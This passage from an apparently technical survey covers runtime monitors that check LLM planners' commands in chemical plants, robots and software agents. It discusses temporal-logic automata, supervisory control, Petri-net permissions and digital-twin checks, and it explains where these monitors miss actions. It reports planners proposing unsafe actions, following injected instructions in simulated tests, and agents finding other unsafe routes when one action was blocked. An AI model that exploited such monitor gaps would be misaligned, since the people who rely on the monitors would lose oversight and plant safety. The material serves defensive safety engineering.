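Schall tested the framework on five synthetic scenarios. Three came from the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant used as a benchmark since 1993, and the others involved a polymer reactor and a dryer. In one experiment, Schall wrote 43 proposals to test the validation layer. In another, Schall ran an LLM 50 times, and it proposed unsafe actions in 10% to 70% of runs, depending on the scenario. The validation layer caught every error of the kinds it covered in both experiments.

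The 10% to 70% range is a useful warning about planners, though it measures unsafe proposals in invented scenarios rather than incoherent paths in a working plant. The perfect detection rate is less impressive than it sounds because it applies only to "covered" proposals, meaning those that fail one of the diagram checks or appear on the forbidden list. A deterministic program should catch everything it has a rule for. The experiments show that Schall's checks work as written, but not how many dangerous actions the rules leave out or how often the checks block sound actions.

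### Rules that nobody wrote

A test by Vyas and Mercangöz gives some idea of what rules can leave out. A test agent submitted a prepared inadmissible proposal in each of the 20 scenarios, and the gates blocked 12. T0 caught four attempts to bypass a protective function, T1 caught six requests for blowdown or emergency cooling without the required evidence, and T3 caught two setpoint changes with missing procedure steps. The other eight went through. Since the gates apply their rules mechanically, no rule excluded those eight, barring a bug. Vyas and Mercangöz caution that the test is not a statistical estimate of the gates' safety, but it is a useful contrast to Schall's 100%.

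A missing rule could let a harmful command through. Suppose the tank's heater has a range of 20 to 80 °C, which is fine for water, and the plant starts using the tank for acetone, which boils at 56 °C, without changing the range. If the planner then submits Monday's command, from 55 to 60 °C, with a good level reading and a complete record, the command will pass every gate and the acetone will boil.

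Something similar happened in OperAItor when the drum that collects condensed liquid from the distillation column began to leak. A planner with only the executability check lowered the drum's level setpoint, which was a permitted command. The controller withdrew more liquid to reach the new target, and the plant stopped after about 23 minutes, when it would have run for about 46 with no planner. A rule against lowering the level setpoint of a leaking vessel would have helped, but only if someone had thought of it beforehand.

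The effect of a missing rule depends on the monitor's default. If the monitor accepts only actions on a permitted list, as OperAItor does for types of command, a gap in the list blocks a valid action. If it uses a list of forbidden actions, like the one in Schall's framework, a gap lets through an action that should have been blocked. Permitted lists therefore make sense for equipment that can do serious damage, and forbidden lists only where a wrong refusal would do more harm than a wrong acceptance.

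LLMs may make it cheaper to write more rules. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, used one to turn a machine-safety standard into a formula for keeping robots away from people:

$$d(t) \ge v_{\max}\,T_{\text{stop}} + 1.5\,d_{\text{brake}}$$

The distance $d(t)$ between person and robot must exceed the distance they could close at maximum relative speed $v_{\max}$ during the system's reaction time $T_{\text{stop}}$, plus one and a half times the robot's maximum braking distance $d_{\text{brake}}$. The LLM helps only at the design stage. Engineers are supposed to verify the result, and ordinary software applies it while the robot runs.

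The engineers' review matters because a deterministic monitor repeats a mistake in a rule every time it applies that rule. With a speed of 2 m/s, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a braking distance of 0.2 metres, the minimum distance is 0.5 metres. If the LLM misread the reaction time as 0.01 seconds, the rule would allow 0.32 metres, and nothing at run time would reveal the error.

### Outdated drawings and false readings

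A rule can also give the wrong result when the plant diagram is out of date. Suppose a maintenance crew connects the tank's drain to a second vessel and nobody updates the diagram. The downstream check still uses the old piping layout, so it accepts a drain command that also floods the second vessel. An outdated diagram can also cause the monitor to block a valid action. If the crew installs a standby pump that is missing from the diagram, the monitor will treat it as equipment the planner made up and block the command to start it, perhaps just when the main pump has failed.

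OperAItor largely avoids this problem. Its software generates the diagram and the ADMIT rule files from the simulator's definitions, and automated tests compare the documented interlocks with the code. In a real plant, someone can move a pipe without updating the drawing, so the gates would probably make more mistakes there than in the simulator. Misra and colleagues warn that incomplete procedures or incorrect constraints can produce misleading verdicts. They want human review of the rules and a traceable source and rationale for each one.

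The evidence gate also fails when a sensor reading is false, because the ledger's fingerprints can reveal that someone altered an entry but not that the entry was wrong from the start. If the tank's gauge sticks at 80% while the real level is 10%, the planner can cite a recent, unaltered reading and pass every gate. The drifting humidity sensor in the RISE kiln trial would have caused the same problem.

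The monitor can catch some of these errors by comparing measurements with each other. Suppose the 1,000-litre tank was 80% full, and the drain has since run for ten minutes at 70 litres a minute with the inlet closed. Only 100 litres should remain, so if the gauge still shows 80%, either the gauge or the flow figure is wrong. OperAItor's procedure for setpoint changes includes a step to verify the measurement, and the monitor could make this comparison there. The step adds no protection if the planner only writes "measurement verified" in its record.

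### Sound actions with incomplete records

The gates can also refuse a good action because the planner filled in the record badly. In the runs that Vyas and Mercangöz analysed for causes of refusal, ADMIT's refusals often came from records in which the planner had left out procedure steps, put them in the wrong order or cited evidence that wasn't in the ledger. If a pump has failed and the planner correctly proposes switching to the standby pump but lists two steps in the wrong order, the standby pump stays off until the planner corrects the list. In these runs, the planner could correct a record and resubmit it without changing the command. OperAItor allows at most four proposals per decision, and if none passes the gates, the monitor sends no new command.

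For each of the 20 scenarios, Vyas and Mercangöz also had an automatic procedure choose the best admissible action, or escalate if no action would keep the plant within limits. The resulting records were flawless, and the gates accepted all 20. This suggests that many of the false blocks come from errors in filling in the records rather than from the rules themselves. A plant should log refusals for faulty records separately, because they reflect how well the planner fills in records more than how well it chooses actions.

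The monitor's software could fill in much of the record, since it already has the level, the operating mode and the pump states. This would prevent many clerical refusals, but it would weaken the evidence gate. On Tuesday, the software would have entered the 22% reading as evidence, and the record would no longer have shown that the planner was treating the tank as full. As a reasonable compromise, the software could supply the readings, and the planner could state which ones it relied on and what it concluded from them. The form might also be worth keeping because the smallest planner in OperAItor did much better with the gates, and Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that the structured record may have helped it produce usable commands.

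## Checking the order of actions with automata, temporal logic and Petri nets

Suppose a laboratory must pass a sample of each batch in a mixing tank before the drain to the next vessel opens. The planner fills the tank, receives a pass, adds another 200 litres and opens the drain. Every command is in range and within the planner's authority, and the ledger records a genuine pass. But the pass came before the planner added the extra 200 litres, so nobody has tested the mixture that leaves the tank.

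A check on the drain command alone would miss this, unless an engineer had designed it to compare the time of the pass with the time of the last filling. A plant has many such ordering requirements, so it is easier to write them all in one notation and let software turn each into a check.

### Three tank rules in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a notation for statements about sequences. It combines ordinary logical operators, such as ¬ for "not" and → for "if ... then", with operators that refer to time. Three of these are enough for the tank. G means "at every step from now on", and F means "now or at some later step". φ W ψ, read "φ weak until ψ", means that φ holds until ψ occurs, or forever if ψ never occurs.

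| Name | Formula | Plain translation |
|---|---|---|
| Heating rule | G(heater on → level above minimum) | The heater is never on when the level is too low. |
| Sampling rule | G(inlet opens → (¬drain opens W sample passes)) | After each filling, the drain stays shut until a sample passes. |
| Switch-off rule | G(heater on → F ¬heater on) | Whenever the heater is on, it goes off at some later time. |

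The heating rule concerns one moment at a time, so the checks in the previous section can handle most of it. The sampling rule also depends on what has already happened, and the switch-off rule depends on what happens later.

### The sampling rule as an automaton

Software can translate an LTL formula into an automaton, which is a machine with a fixed set of states that changes state as events arrive. The automaton for the sampling rule has three states, and it starts in Clear because the tank is empty:

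| Current state | Inlet opens | Sample passes | Drain opens | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Untested | Clear | Clear | Clear |
| Untested | Untested | Clear | **Violated** | Untested |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

A good batch and the topped-up batch take it through these states:

| Step | Good trace | State | Bad trace | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
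| 1 | Inlet opens | Untested | Inlet opens | Untested |
| 2 | Heater on | Untested | Sample passes | Clear |
| 3 | Sample passes | Clear | Inlet opens | Untested |
| 4 | Drain opens | Clear | Drain opens | **Violated** |

The monitor looks up the next state before it passes on a command. At step 4 of the bad trace it would find "Violated", refuse the drain command and leave the automaton in Untested. It doesn't need to search the log, because the current state contains everything about the past that the rule depends on. But the monitor has to receive every relevant event. If an operator opens the inlet by hand and no sensor reports it, the automaton stays in Clear and the monitor allows the untested batch to be drained.

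### Satisfied, violated or still open

At any point in a trace, a rule's verdict is "violated" if no continuation can satisfy it, "satisfied" if no continuation can violate it, and "open" otherwise.

The heating and sampling rules can be violated but never permanently satisfied while the plant keeps running, because the next batch could break them. The first passing sample permanently satisfies the requirement "a sample passes at some point", which remains undecided until then. The switch-off rule never gets a final verdict, because a heater that has been on for ten hours may go off in the next minute, and one that is off may come on again and stay on.

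A safety formula is one whose every violation becomes final after a finite number of steps. Rodríguez and Sánchez use this definition in *SafeTap*, a system for controlling a walking robot. A rule about the order of two paint colours can be a safety formula, since the term does not refer to danger. A monitor can enforce a safety formula only by blocking events if it can refuse the event that would cause the violation.

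Blocking actions can't make the planner turn off the heater, so it can't enforce the switch-off rule. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with software agents that had to read each file back after writing it. A guardrail could block a write, but it could not make the agent read the file afterwards. The Soteria system therefore checks the plan for the missing step before it starts.

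Adding a deadline, such as "the heater goes off within 60 minutes", turns the switch-off rule into a safety formula. Blocking actions still isn't enough to enforce it, since something has to turn the heater off at minute 60. A timer in the basic control system could do this.

### Validating a whole plan before it starts

Plan validation uses a list of preconditions and effects for each action. Heating, for example, requires enough liquid and has the effect "batch warm". The validator uses these lists to carry the state forward from step to step, as the earlier example of "drain, then heat" required. Xu, Liu and Kong (2026), in *SafePilot*, a framework for plans that LLMs write for robots and other physical systems, also require the plan to obey general constraints and reach its goal. For a plan $a_1, \dots, a_n$ that starts in state $s_0$, the conditions are:

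$$s_{i-1} \in \text{Pre}(a_i), \qquad s_i = T(s_{i-1}, a_i), \qquad s_i \in S_C, \qquad s_n \in S_g$$

$\text{Pre}(a_i)$ is the set of states in which action $a_i$ may start, and $T$ applies its effects. $S_C$ contains the states that obey the constraints, and $S_g$ contains those that meet the goal. Suppose the goal is a warm batch in the next vessel and the plan is "fill, take a sample, drain". If the sample passes, every precondition holds and the plan breaks no rule, but the final state is outside $S_g$ because the plan has no heating step. The automaton for the sampling rule would not detect the missing step.

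Xu and colleagues prefer to check whole plans rather than approve each step as the LLM writes it, because individually valid steps can lead to a dead end. On the tank, a planner might fill all 1,000 litres with water, leaving no room for the 100 litres of concentrate the recipe needs. When a plan fails the check, SafePilot returns the reasons to the LLM, which writes a complete new plan.

Soteria's plans can also branch, for example "if the sample passes, drain; otherwise heat again". Dafny, a program that checks proofs automatically, then tests every branch against the rules.

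These checks assume that actions have their listed effects. If the inlet valve sticks, "fill" won't fill the tank, and the heating step is unsafe even though the plan passed. Soteria therefore compares the result of each action with its listed effect and aborts if they differ. The tank's monitor could likewise read the level gauge between filling and heating. Listed effects also leave out amounts and durations, which require a model of the plant's physical behaviour.

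### Events the monitor cannot refuse

A monitor can block a command to open a tank's drain, but it can't stop the level from falling once the drain is open. Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham built supervisory control theory on this distinction in the 1980s. Their method takes a finite-state model of the plant, a list of forbidden states, and a list of the events that a supervisor can block. It calculates which commands the supervisor must block.

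The tank's level can be high, middle or low, where "low" means below the heating minimum. The heater is on or off and the drain is open or closed, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 states. The two states with the heater on and the level low are forbidden. The monitor can refuse any heater or drain command, but when the drain is open, the level can fall from high to middle and from middle to low without a command.

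The calculation starts with the states that are not forbidden and repeatedly removes those from which an unrefusable event leads outside the remaining set:

$$W_0 = Q \setminus B, \qquad W_{j+1} = W_j \setminus \{\, s : \text{an unrefusable event leads from } s \text{ out of } W_j \,\}$$

$Q$ is the set of all states, $B$ is the set of forbidden ones, and the sign $\setminus$ means "without".

| Round | States removed | Reason | States left |
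|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Heater on, level low, drain open or closed | Forbidden | 10 |
| 1 | Heater on, drain open, level middle | The level can fall to low | 9 |
| 2 | Heater on, drain open, level high | The level can fall to middle, a state removed in round 1 | 8 |
| 3 | None | | 8 |

The monitor blocks every command that leads to a removed state, so it won't allow the drain to open while the heater is on, even if the tank is full. The plan might include turning the heater off a minute later, but the monitor can only block commands, so it can't ensure this happens. It will therefore block some sound plans.

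A full calculation also removes dead ends, meaning states from which the plant can no longer finish its task. This can expose new states from which an event the supervisor cannot refuse leads out of the set, so the calculation repeats both kinds of removal until neither changes anything. The resulting supervisor is the most permissive one possible for the model. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) shows, in a version of Ramadge and Wonham's result, that any other supervisor that is safe and always leaves a way to finish must refuse at least the same commands in the states it reaches. So if this supervisor blocks a sound action, the remedy is to change the model or the equipment.

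The tank example shows how the equipment can be at fault. Suppose the model also allows a leak, so that the level can fall even with the drain closed. The calculation then removes the two remaining states with the heater on, leaving six with it off. The monitor would block all heating, and no batch could be finished. An interlock that cuts the heater when the level reaches the minimum would solve this. A falling level would then lead to "level low, heater off", and only the two forbidden states would have to be removed. But every leak or draining of a heated tank could place a demand on the interlock, so an engineer might keep the rule against heating with the drain open.

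Gu and Zhu found a similar fault in their paper's worked example, a software release. An agent prepares and tests an update, obtains approval and starts the rollout. The rollout then finishes by itself, but an incident can freeze all releases before it does. A safe supervisor would therefore have to block every deployment. Gu and Zhu solved the problem by splitting the rollout in two, with a final "publish" command that the supervisor can refuse.

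### Permissions that an action uses up

An automaton for the rule "at most one draining per passed sample" needs a separate state for every possible number of unused passes. A Petri net can handle the rule without these separate states. The net consists of places, which hold marks, and transitions, which take marks from some places and add marks to others. Gu and Zhu use such a net to control an LLM agent's access to its tools, and represent permissions, approvals and budgets as marks.

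On the tank, each passed sample would add a mark to a place called "may drain", and opening the drain would take one away. If the place is empty, the monitor refuses the drain command, however persuasively the planner words it. The number of marks is

$$M = M_0 + n_{\text{pass}} - n_{\text{drain}} \ge 0,$$

where $M_0$ is the number at the start and the other terms count passes and drainings so far. If the place starts empty, drainings can never outnumber passes. This one extra place enforces the rule for any number of batches.

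Software that only stored "sample passed: yes" could authorise any number of drainings with one pass, because reading the entry doesn't use it up. The counting rule prevents this, but it would not catch the top-up from the start of this section, because the mark is still unused when the planner adds the extra liquid. Gu and Zhu solve a similar problem by attaching information to the marks, such as a fingerprint of the approved software. A mark on the tank could carry a batch number. Each opening of the inlet would start a new number, so the old pass would no longer match.

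Gu and Zhu tested the admission rules with a script in place of an LLM, running 10,000 simulated releases at each setting. The script sometimes proposed deploying at once, as if following an injected instruction, and sometimes proposed a legitimate step too early. The Petri net allowed no unauthorised deployments, because by design it can't deploy without an approval mark. Every task finished, though the net refused about 1.5 harmless but premature proposals per release. A simulated classifier that looked only for injected instructions allowed unauthorised deployments in about 15% of releases even when there were no injections, because it ignored legitimate steps proposed too early. The test does not show how an LLM would react to the refusals.

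The net's guarantee also holds for the running system if the net starts in the system's true state and keeps matching it, the list of forbidden states covers everything unsafe, no action bypasses the monitor, and every relevant outside event is reported. Gu and Zhu consider the software that matches proposals to transitions the most error-prone part. In a plant, unreported events may be just as serious, because people open valves by hand and sensors fail. If a reported event doesn't fit the net, the monitor stops accepting commands and calls a person, but it can't do this for an unreported event.

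### When refusing less causes more refusals

The most permissive supervisor refuses as little as possible at each step. Gu and Zhu show that it can still cause more refusals in total than a stricter one when the planner keeps trying.

Their example has a simple structure that also works for the tank. Suppose a batch is ready, and the planner can either send it on or put the tank on hold first. Holding is safe. During a hold, however, the planner often proposes to heat the tank with the drain open, and the monitor refuses each time until the planner proposes to send the batch on. Let $a$ be the probability that the planner chooses the hold, and $b$ the probability that each proposal during the hold is the unsafe one. The permissive monitor allows the hold, while a stricter one refuses it and waits for the planner to send the batch on directly. The expected numbers of refusals are

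$$\text{permissive: } \frac{ab}{1-b}, \qquad \text{strict: } \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.95$, the permissive monitor averages 9.5 refusals per batch and the strict one averages 1. As $b$ approaches 1, the permissive monitor's average grows without limit. If $b$ is 0.2, the permissive monitor averages fewer refusals than the strict one, 0.125 against 1.

The best monitor depends on the planner's habits. Gu and Zhu derive a rule that refuses a safe action if allowing it has a higher expected cost than refusing it. In the software release, the agent may run the tests and the security scan in either order, but it tends to request deployment once the tests are done. The rule forces the scan to come first if the probability of such a request exceeds 43/60 (about 72%). When the probability is 90%, forcing the scan first reduces the extra refusals caused by these requests from about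 4.4 to 1.2 per release.

The calculation assumes that the planner draws its next proposal from the same probabilities after every refusal, and that the monitor does not reveal which actions it would accept. Neither assumption holds in the proposal loop described earlier, because the monitor returns its reasons and the planner is supposed to learn from them. A planner given the reason "drain is open" would probably stop proposing to heat, so the effect should be smaller in a plant. It would remain if the planner ignored feedback or kept following an injected instruction.

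If retries were limited, the surplus refusals would cause some tasks to fail. With at most four proposals, the tank's planner would fail 43% of the time under the permissive monitor ($0.5 \times 0.95^3$) and 6% under the strict one ($0.5^4$).

Wrong estimates of how the planner behaves can't make the strict monitor unsafe, since it allows only actions that the permissive one would also allow, but they can make tasks take many more proposals. In one of Gu and Zhu's examples, the planner needs an average of 100 proposals to finish a task under a monitor based on bad estimates, compared with 2 under the permissive monitor. A plant should therefore start with the permissive monitor and add restrictions only after its logs show where the planner gets stuck.

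### Soteria's results and a robot's shield

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks: 50 in airline reservations, 114 in retail orders and 43 involving files and documents. None involved physical equipment. Soteria first has an LLM write a plan and checks it. While the agent works, a monitor then blocks any action that would break a rule, and the plan shows the agent what it could do instead. The results with Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four models tested, were:

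| Task set | Tasks with a violation, no guardrail | Completed without a violation, no guardrail | Completed without a violation, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 18.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail | 12.3% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Files and documents | 44.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

Soteria had no violations with any model. Like Schall's perfect detection rate, this result covers only the rules that the monitor enforced, and the researchers corrected some rules and added others while auditing the results. The completion rates are more informative. The agent finished far more airline and retail tasks when it had a checked plan to return to after a refusal. On the file tasks, however, the agent without a guardrail completed 30.2%, including tasks completed with violations, compared with 18.6% for Soteria, so strict enforcement can reduce the number of tasks completed.

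Checking the plan does not replace the monitor, because the agent may depart from the plan. In airline tests with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, plan checking without the monitor still left 12 violations. With Opus, using both raised the cost of an airline task from $0.32 without a guardrail to about $0.80.

Blocking actions without giving the agent a good way to continue can do much worse. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies, including one of agents that handle customer transactions. In that study, blocking 94% of the unsafe actions still left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correct in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes. Soteria's retail and airline tasks come from a later version of the same benchmark, so its checked plans may explain part of the difference in results, though the models also differed. Dantas and colleagues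 give seven of the field's nine main claims their lowest grade of certainty, usually because each claim rests on one or two studies in a narrow area.

SafeTap instead uses a monitor, called a shield, that replaces an unsafe command with a permitted one. An LLM translates instructions for a four-legged robot into a 17-bit command that includes gait, speed and turning direction. If the ground is slippery, for example, the speed may not exceed level 3, so the shield would correct a command for level 5. Like Ramadge and Wonham's supervisor, the shield is calculated to allow for every possible change in the surroundings. Rodríguez and Sánchez report that it eliminated the LLM's unsafe behaviour in a simulated robot and added negligible delay.

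Correcting an action avoids a round of replanning and suits a robot that must keep its balance. It is riskier in a plant, where the shield would send a command the planner did not propose. If the planner requests 70 °C and the shield sends 65 °C, the later steps may still be based on a batch at 70 °C. The monitor would have to report the change to the planner and validate the remaining steps again.

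### What a finite rulebook cannot do

More rules can reduce the number of mistakes, but Pérez-Acle (2026) proves in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* that no rulebook, however long, can eliminate them if the AI submits arbitrary computer programs. A gatekeeper that reads a program and allows it only with evidence that a machine can check in finite time cannot approve every program that never performs a forbidden action while rejecting every program that does.

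The proof uses programs of the form "solve this puzzle, then perform the forbidden action". Such a program is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution. For example, a program could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes and open a valve if it finds one. This program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem in mathematics, is true. A gatekeeper who could certify every safe program could also recognize every computation that never stops, which Alan Turing's work on the halting problem rules out. Unsafe programs can still be detected, because a gatekeeper who watches a program run will catch every forbidden action that occurs.

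The theorem applies when the language can express any computation with no limit on running time, the rule concerns the program's visible behavior, and every approval comes with checkable evidence. A planner that submits a short list of commands from a fixed menu does not meet the first condition, so a monitor can in principle classify all of its plans correctly against a finite model of the tank. The theorem becomes relevant if the planner writes control programs with loops. A time limit would make those programs checkable, but for some of them, any checker that is always right would need about as long as the limit itself, which is no better than running the program in a simulator.

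Pérez-Acle also shows what a gatekeeper can still guarantee. Let $O$ be the programs that it must allow and $P$ all the permitted ones. It needs a checkable list $A$ such that

$$O \subseteq A \subseteq P,$$

so that $A$ contains everything in $O$ and nothing outside $P$. The gatekeeper may wrongly refuse programs in $P$ that are not on the list, but never one in $O$. A plant can use the same idea with ordinary commands. It could decide in advance that the monitor must never block starting a standby pump after a pump failure, or emergency cooling at high temperature, and test those cases individually. False blocks elsewhere would matter less.

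A simple list of forbidden actions can block many safe programs even where perfect classification is possible. Pérez-Acle tested the rule "allow only programs that contain no forbidden action anywhere" on small finite models. It never allowed an unsafe one, but it blocked 28% of the safe models with three states and 53% of those with five. These false blocks came from the crudeness of the list rather than from the theorem. In practice, cautious rules are much more likely to block sound actions than unsolvable problems are. In a test with 2.2 million random programs, every violation that occurred appeared within 128 steps.

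### State explosion and the cost of writing rules

The 12 states of the tank fit in a short table. Ten such tanks have $12^{10}$, or about 62 billion, combined states, and the supervisory calculation may have to visit all of them. This growth is called state explosion. SafeTap has the same problem on a single robot, where 17 bits for the command and 20 for the surroundings give $2^{37}$, or about 137 billion, combinations at each step. Rodríguez and Sánchez therefore write rules about whole numbers, such as "speed at most 3", instead of listing individual bits.

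Checking known rules while the plant runs takes much less computation than calculating a full supervisor. Forty automata with three states each have about 12 quintillion combined states, but the monitor needs only 40 lookups per event because it can follow each automaton separately. However, it no longer looks ahead to events it cannot refuse, and it may not notice that two rules conflict. If one rule requires a rinse before heating and another requires heating before the rinse, the planner cannot satisfy both. A sensible compromise is to calculate a full supervisor for each tank and use separate automata for rules that connect the tanks.

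Writing the rules still takes human work. He et al. needed a few hours for each of their three task sets, which had 24, 33 and 41 formulas. An LLM drafted the formulas from policy documents, and the researchers checked the drafts against the documents clause by clause. A plant would probably take much longer, because its requirements are scattered across procedures, diagrams and operators' memories.

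The human check is essential. On one benchmark in the review by Dantas and colleagues, only 24.8% to 34.2% of LLM translations into PDDL, a standard language for describing the preconditions and effects of actions, had the right meaning. SafePilot also uses an LLM to translate its rules, so it can make the same kind of mistake.

A wrong formula can look correct. Someone might write the sampling rule as "¬drain opens W sample passes", without the part that repeats it after each filling. This version works on the first batch, but the first passing sample satisfies it permanently, so the planner can drain every later batch untested. Engineers can catch such mistakes by running each rule on short traces whose verdicts they know, including some that cover several batches in a row. They need valid traces as well as invalid ones, since a rule that blocks every draining would pass a test made up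 only of invalid traces.

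## Predicting what an action will do to the plant

A simulation can catch harmful actions that no rule forbids, such as lowering the level setpoint of OperAItor's leaking drum. Simulating the next half hour would have shown the drum running low. When Vyas and Mercangöz used such a simulation as the monitor, it instead selected a lower production rate and a higher temperature setpoint at the top of the column, which kept enough liquid in the drum until the leak ended.

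### Comparing an action with doing nothing

The monitor copies the plant's current state, including levels, temperatures, valve positions and known faults, into the digital twin. It applies the proposed action and runs the simulation forward over a fixed period, called the horizon. Then it returns to the copied state and simulates the same period without the action. It needs this second run because conditions in a plant with a fault may already be getting worse. For example, a tank level of 80% is a bad result if the level would otherwise have stayed at 60%, but a good one if it would have reached 95%.

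OperAItor predicts 30 minutes ahead. The twin keeps every fault that is active at the start and leaves out later events, including repairs. Vyas and colleagues note in their tutorial that such a run catches valid but unreachable setpoints, such as a lower temperature target when the cooling is already at its maximum.

ADMIT's optional gate, T4, turns the comparison into a number. For a variable $v$ with an upper limit $L_v$, the margin is

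$$m_v = \frac{L_v - s_v}{L_v - s_v^{\text{nom}}}$$

where $s_v$ is the predicted value and $s_v^{\text{nom}}$ the normal one. The margin is 1 at the normal value, 0 at the limit and negative beyond it. For a lower limit, both differences change sign. The monitor takes $m$, the smallest margin of any variable, and finds its lowest point in each run. T4 refuses the action if the run with the action crosses a limit, or if

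$$\min_{t} m_{\text{action}}(t) < \min_{t} m_{\text{none}}(t) - 0.2.$$

Suppose the mixing tank is normally 60% full and overflows at 100%. Its drain is partly blocked, so the level will peak at 80% if nobody does anything. The planner proposes to open the inlet further, and the twin predicts a peak of 92%:

$$m_{\text{action}} = \frac{100-92}{100-60} = 0.2, \qquad m_{\text{none}} = \frac{100-80}{100-60} = 0.5$$

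The action costs 0.3 of the margin, more than the allowed 0.2, so T4 refuses it even though the tank would not overflow.

The formula misses two kinds of loss. It counts only the smallest margin, so if the level margin is already 0.5, an action could lower the temperature margin from 1 to 0.5 and the calculated loss would be zero. Small losses can also add up along an action path. Three successive actions that each reduce the smallest margin by 0.15 would all pass and take it from 0.5 to 0.05, because each accepted action becomes part of the next "no action" run. To prevent this, the monitor could also compare the margin after each action with the margin at the start of the path.

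T4 can also block a useful action. If the plant is going to trip anyway, an action that delays the trip by 15 minutes gives the operators time to respond, but T4 blocks it if the run still crosses a limit. OperAItor's separate digital-twin monitor could allow it. That monitor first checks for a proposal that achieves full recovery, which means returning the plant to acceptable conditions for at least two minutes without crossing a limit or causing new high-priority alarms. If there is none, it ranks the proposals, placing a later trip above an earlier one, and uses the best if it improves on doing nothing. The ranking was important in runs where GPT-5 nano could make a new decision every five minutes, because its first proposal achieved full recovery in only 3% of decisions.

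The planner has to find good proposals itself, because the simulation cannot supply them. In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas and colleagues tested two small OpenAI models on a simulated reactor whose cooling valve had stuck nearly closed. GPT-4.1-mini found acceptable setpoints in all ten runs, typically after about two refusals. The older GPT-4o-mini did so in only four, mostly because it ran out of attempts.

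### Altering an action instead of refusing it

A predictive safety filter also simulates ahead, but it changes an unsafe action as little as possible instead of refusing it. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, designed one for reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error and may therefore propose many bad actions. At each step, the filter solves this problem:

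$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \lVert u_{\text{prop}} - u_0 \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i),\quad x_i \in X,\quad u_i \in U,\quad x_N \in S$$

Here $u_{\text{prop}}$ is the proposed input, and $u_0, \dots, u_{N-1}$ is a plan the filter computes itself using the plant model $f$. Every predicted state must stay within the limits $X$, and every input within the equipment's range $U$. The plan must end in $S$, a set of states in which a known controller can keep the plant safe indefinitely. The filter sends only the first input, $u_0$, and solves the problem again at the next step. If the proposal is safe, $u_0$ equals $u_{\text{prop}}$.

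Suppose the 1,000-litre tank holds 880 litres, the drain is closed and the inlet delivers 50 litres a minute. The valve is slow, so the flow can change by at most 50 litres a minute from one minute to the next. The planner asks for 100 litres a minute. After one minute the tank would hold 980 litres, which is still within the limit. But the flow could then fall only to 50, and the tank would overflow a minute later at 1,030 litres. The largest flow that leaves enough time to close the valve satisfies

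$$880 + u + (u - 50) \le 1{,}000,$$

so the filter sends 85 litres a minute.

If the filter finds no plan at some later step, it follows the rest of its last successful one, which still leads to a safe state. A monitor that only blocks actions has no such plan, so it leaves the plant on its present course, which is a problem if the tank is already filling.

Altering an action works for quantities, such as reducing a flow from 100 litres a minute to 85, but a command to start a pump can't be adjusted slightly to make it safe. The planner's later steps may also no longer fit the altered action, as with SafeTap's shield. An overcautious filter is harder to notice than an overcautious monitor because it produces no false blocks to count. It might reduce a sound request from 100 litres a minute to 70, and the only symptom would be slower production. A plant that uses a filter should therefore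 log the size of every change.

### A three-part approval rule for roll-to-roll manufacturing

Roll-to-roll machines print or coat a long flexible film as it passes over rollers, and the wrong tension can wrinkle or damage the film. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems*, used LLM agents to retune the controllers that hold the tension. Unlike OperAItor's planner, these agents may change the tuning, but only if a simulation shows that the new settings meet three conditions:

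- The motor torques, and the speed at which they change, stay within their limits throughout the run.
- Performance improves on the current settings, as measured by tracking error, overshoot and settling time together.
- The worst deviation from the target stays below a tolerance $\delta$ when the model's physical parameters $\theta$ vary by up to $\epsilon$:

$$\max_{\lVert \Delta\theta \rVert \le \epsilon} \lVert y(\theta + \Delta\theta) - y_{\text{ref}} \rVert_\infty < \delta$$

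Other monitors would benefit most from the third condition, because it tests an action on a range of plausible plants instead of a single model. The second condition is flawed as written because it combines an error in newtons, an overshoot in per cent and a time in seconds into a single vector length. For the first controller these were 0.38, 16.31 and 1.62, so overshoot dominates the result. Unless the software rescales the values, a change that doubled the tracking error but reduced overshoot by one percentage point would count as an improvement.

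Although the abstract mentions a lab-scale system, the "real" line in the tests was itself a simulation, with six spans of film. The approving simulation had deliberately wrong parameters, which Li and colleagues put at 8.3% to 50% off. Roller friction, for example, was 15 on the "real" line and 10 in the model. In one test the tension target for one span jumped from 20 to 44 newtons, and in the other the film's speed rose tenfold. The tension errors were:

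| | Tension test | Speed test |
|---|---|---|
| First settings | 2.36 N | 1.67 N |
| Final settings | 1.04 N | 0.29 N |
| Reduction | 55.7% | 82.4% |
| Conventional predictive controller | 1.62 N | 1.01 N |

The first settings had an error of only 0.38 N in the tuning simulation, about one-sixth of the error on the "real" line. Even so, the changes that passed the flawed simulation reduced the error on that line. A model can be badly wrong about the size of an error and still be right about which of two settings is better. Li and colleagues do not report how many changes the rule refused, so the study gives no rate of false blocks or missed actions.

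### A forecast instead of a digital twin

Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Agentic Control*, replaced the twin with a general forecasting model, Google's TimesFM. They used recordings from SWaT, an experimental water-treatment plant, and tried to keep the level of one tank below 1,000 mm. TimesFM predicts the next 24 readings from the last 720. If the forecast exceeds the threshold, an LLM proposes three ways to drain the tank, and the monitor subtracts the drained water from the forecast:

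$$\hat{y}'_t = \hat{y}_t + \mu \cdot \min(t+1,\, d)$$

The forecast level is $\hat{y}_t$, the drain rate $\mu$ is negative and measured in millimetres per time step, and $d$ is the number of steps the drain stays open. The monitor picks the action with the lowest predicted peak level and rejects any action predicted to produce a higher peak than taking no action.

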